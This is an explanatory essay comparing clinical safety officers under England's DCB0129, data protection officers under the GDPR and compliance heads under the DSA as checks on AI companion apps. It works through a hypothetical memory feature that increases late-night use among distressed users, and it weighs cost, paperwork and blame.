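DCB0129 is the English standard for companies that make health software. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide by the consultancy Safehand, explains that the company must appoint a currently registered clinician with training and experience in safety. A related standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that use the software, such as hospitals, to appoint one too.

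The officer's main task is to oversee the safety case, a documented argument that the software is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence includes a hazard log, which, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, must track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. In a prescribing system, for example, a nurse might read micrograms as milligrams. The developers could spell out the unit and make her confirm it, and the clinical safety officer would then judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The Professional Record Standards Body, which writes standards for care records, similarly says the officer uses clinical experience to judge whether the measures against each risk are appropriate and effective.

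The PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) lists two required approvals, one from its clinical safety officer, Steve Bentley, and one from NHS England's Clinical Safety Group. Bentley approved version 0.2 on 29 September 2023. Anyone who doubts the safety case therefore knows whom to ask and which version he approved, whereas Reuters could report only that Meta's chief ethicist had approved the company's chatbot rules.

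NHS England's group checks products from outside the manufacturer. According to NHS England, the group reviews the safety documents for products in one of its supplier catalogues and issues a Clinical Authority to Release once a product has passed the other assessments. Of the three systems, this comes closest to the authority to block a launch. It works because the NHS is the customer, whereas a company that sells subscriptions to the public has no single buyer who can insist on seeing a safety case.

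DCB0129 has no equivalent of the GDPR's ban on dismissal, so a company could replace an officer who refused to sign with a more compliant clinician. However, any clinician who approved something they knew to be unsafe would risk their registration, so a replacement may be hard to find.

Published safety cases are poor evidence of how often these officers change a product. The PRSB's *Core Information Standard*, for example, has a table that lists each requirement, including the one for a clinical safety officer, with a "Y" for compliance and a reference to another section. A list of the hazards for which the officer rejected the developers' first solution would be much more informative.

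### A memory feature due on Friday

Suppose the safety lead of a companion app receives the results of a trial of a new memory feature, which lets the companion bring up things that users told it weeks ago. The company gave the feature to 5,000 users and withheld it from another 5,000. Each group included 400 people whose messages showed signs of distress. Of these, 108 (27%) of those with the feature chatted after 2 a.m. on at least four nights a week, compared with 48 (12%) of those without it.

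A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. If the app has two million users and 8% of them are distressed, a full release would mean about 24,000 more people chatting at night. But the trial doesn't show that anyone was harmed, since some users may have been awake anyway and glad of the company. The safety lead wants a month to find out and to test a version that doesn't bring up old conversations after 11 p.m. Management wants to ship on Friday because users love the feature.

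If she were the data protection officer, she could examine the usage data herself and write to the chief executive on Wednesday, and he couldn't tell her to soften her advice. Her best argument would be that the GDPR requires an impact assessment before a company uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Storing what distressed people confide would probably qualify. If nobody has done the assessment, a release on Friday would be illegal, whatever the directors think about sleep. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must first consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six.

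However, the company carries out the assessment itself and decides whether it has reduced the risk enough. Management could add a switch that turns the memory off, declare the remaining risk acceptable and ship on time. She could call the regulator on Thursday, but it would probably not intervene by Friday. The regulator would also be more familiar with complaints about storing health information without proper consent than with complaints about 2 a.m. conversations that users chose to have.

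As head of compliance under the DSA, she would have a better legal argument about the harm itself. The app would need to be much larger for her to hold that role, and at 45 million users the same rates would mean 540,000 more people chatting at night. The company would have to assess the risks before releasing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and she could take the trial results directly to the board. The directors might reply that they would watch the figures after the launch and fix any problem then. If they voted to ship, her warning would stay on file, and an auditor or the Commission might read it a year later. The company would then find it harder to claim it hadn't known of the risk, but users would have had the feature in the meantime.

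DCB0129 would apply only if the company offered a version to the NHS, perhaps for patients waiting for therapy, and she were a registered clinician, such as a mental health nurse. She could then enter night-time use in the hazard log as a possible cause of lost sleep and worsening depression, and refuse to approve the safety case until the company had tested the 11 p.m. limit. Management would have two days to find another clinician willing to sign, and that clinician would see her entry in the log. Management could more easily hold back the NHS version and release the memory feature to ordinary customers on Friday. The standard doesn't cover a companion sold directly to the public, so nearly all of the 24,000 would still get the feature.

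### Cost, paperwork and blame

Small companies complain about the cost of such officers. If a ten-person companion app with €1 million in annual revenue hired an outside officer for 50 days a year at €800 a day, it would pay €40,000, or 4% of its revenue. That is a lot for a company that may not be profitable. The German government presents its draft law as a cut in bureaucracy for the same reason.

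The BvD's *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025), a statement by the German association of data protection officers, replies that abolishing the officer would leave a company's other duties in place. Managers would have to do the work themselves or pay lawyers for advice. The association is defending its members' jobs, but de lege data also expects companies to find that they must still comply with data protection law without an officer. An exemption based on size would make even less sense for emotional safety, because users can become just as attached to a small company's companion as to a large company's.

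Organisations can save money by sharing an officer. About a third of the data protection officers in the European review served several organisations, and 8fold Governance's *Clinical safety officer CSO support* advertises outsourced clinical safety officers. But several authorities worried that outside officers took on too many clients. An officer with 25 clients and 250 working days a year would have ten days a year for each client, which is hardly enough to read the test results of an app that changes every month.

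Box-ticking is a more serious problem because it can use up an officer's time without improving the product. In the median country, a third of respondents had their data protection officer draft or carry out impact assessments, although the law gives that job to the company, with the officer advising. An officer who writes an assessment herself can't check it very well. The completed assessments may also make her look very busy to her employer and to an auditor who counts them.

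The rules also leave legal responsibility with the organisation and its managers, but people often act as if the officer had taken it over. On average, about 20% of respondents to the European review had made the data protection officer responsible for whether the organisation used data lawfully. Safehand warns against the common belief that a clinical safety officer is personally accountable, when accountability stays with top management. Executives may find this belief convenient, since after a user's death they could say that their expert had approved the product.

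A safety officer who expects to be blamed may object to everything until her colleagues stop listening, or write warnings too vague to be proved wrong. It would be fairer to require two signatures before releasing a memory feature, for example. The safety lead would sign the finding that the feature may keep distressed people awake, and the chief executive would sign the decision to release it anyway.
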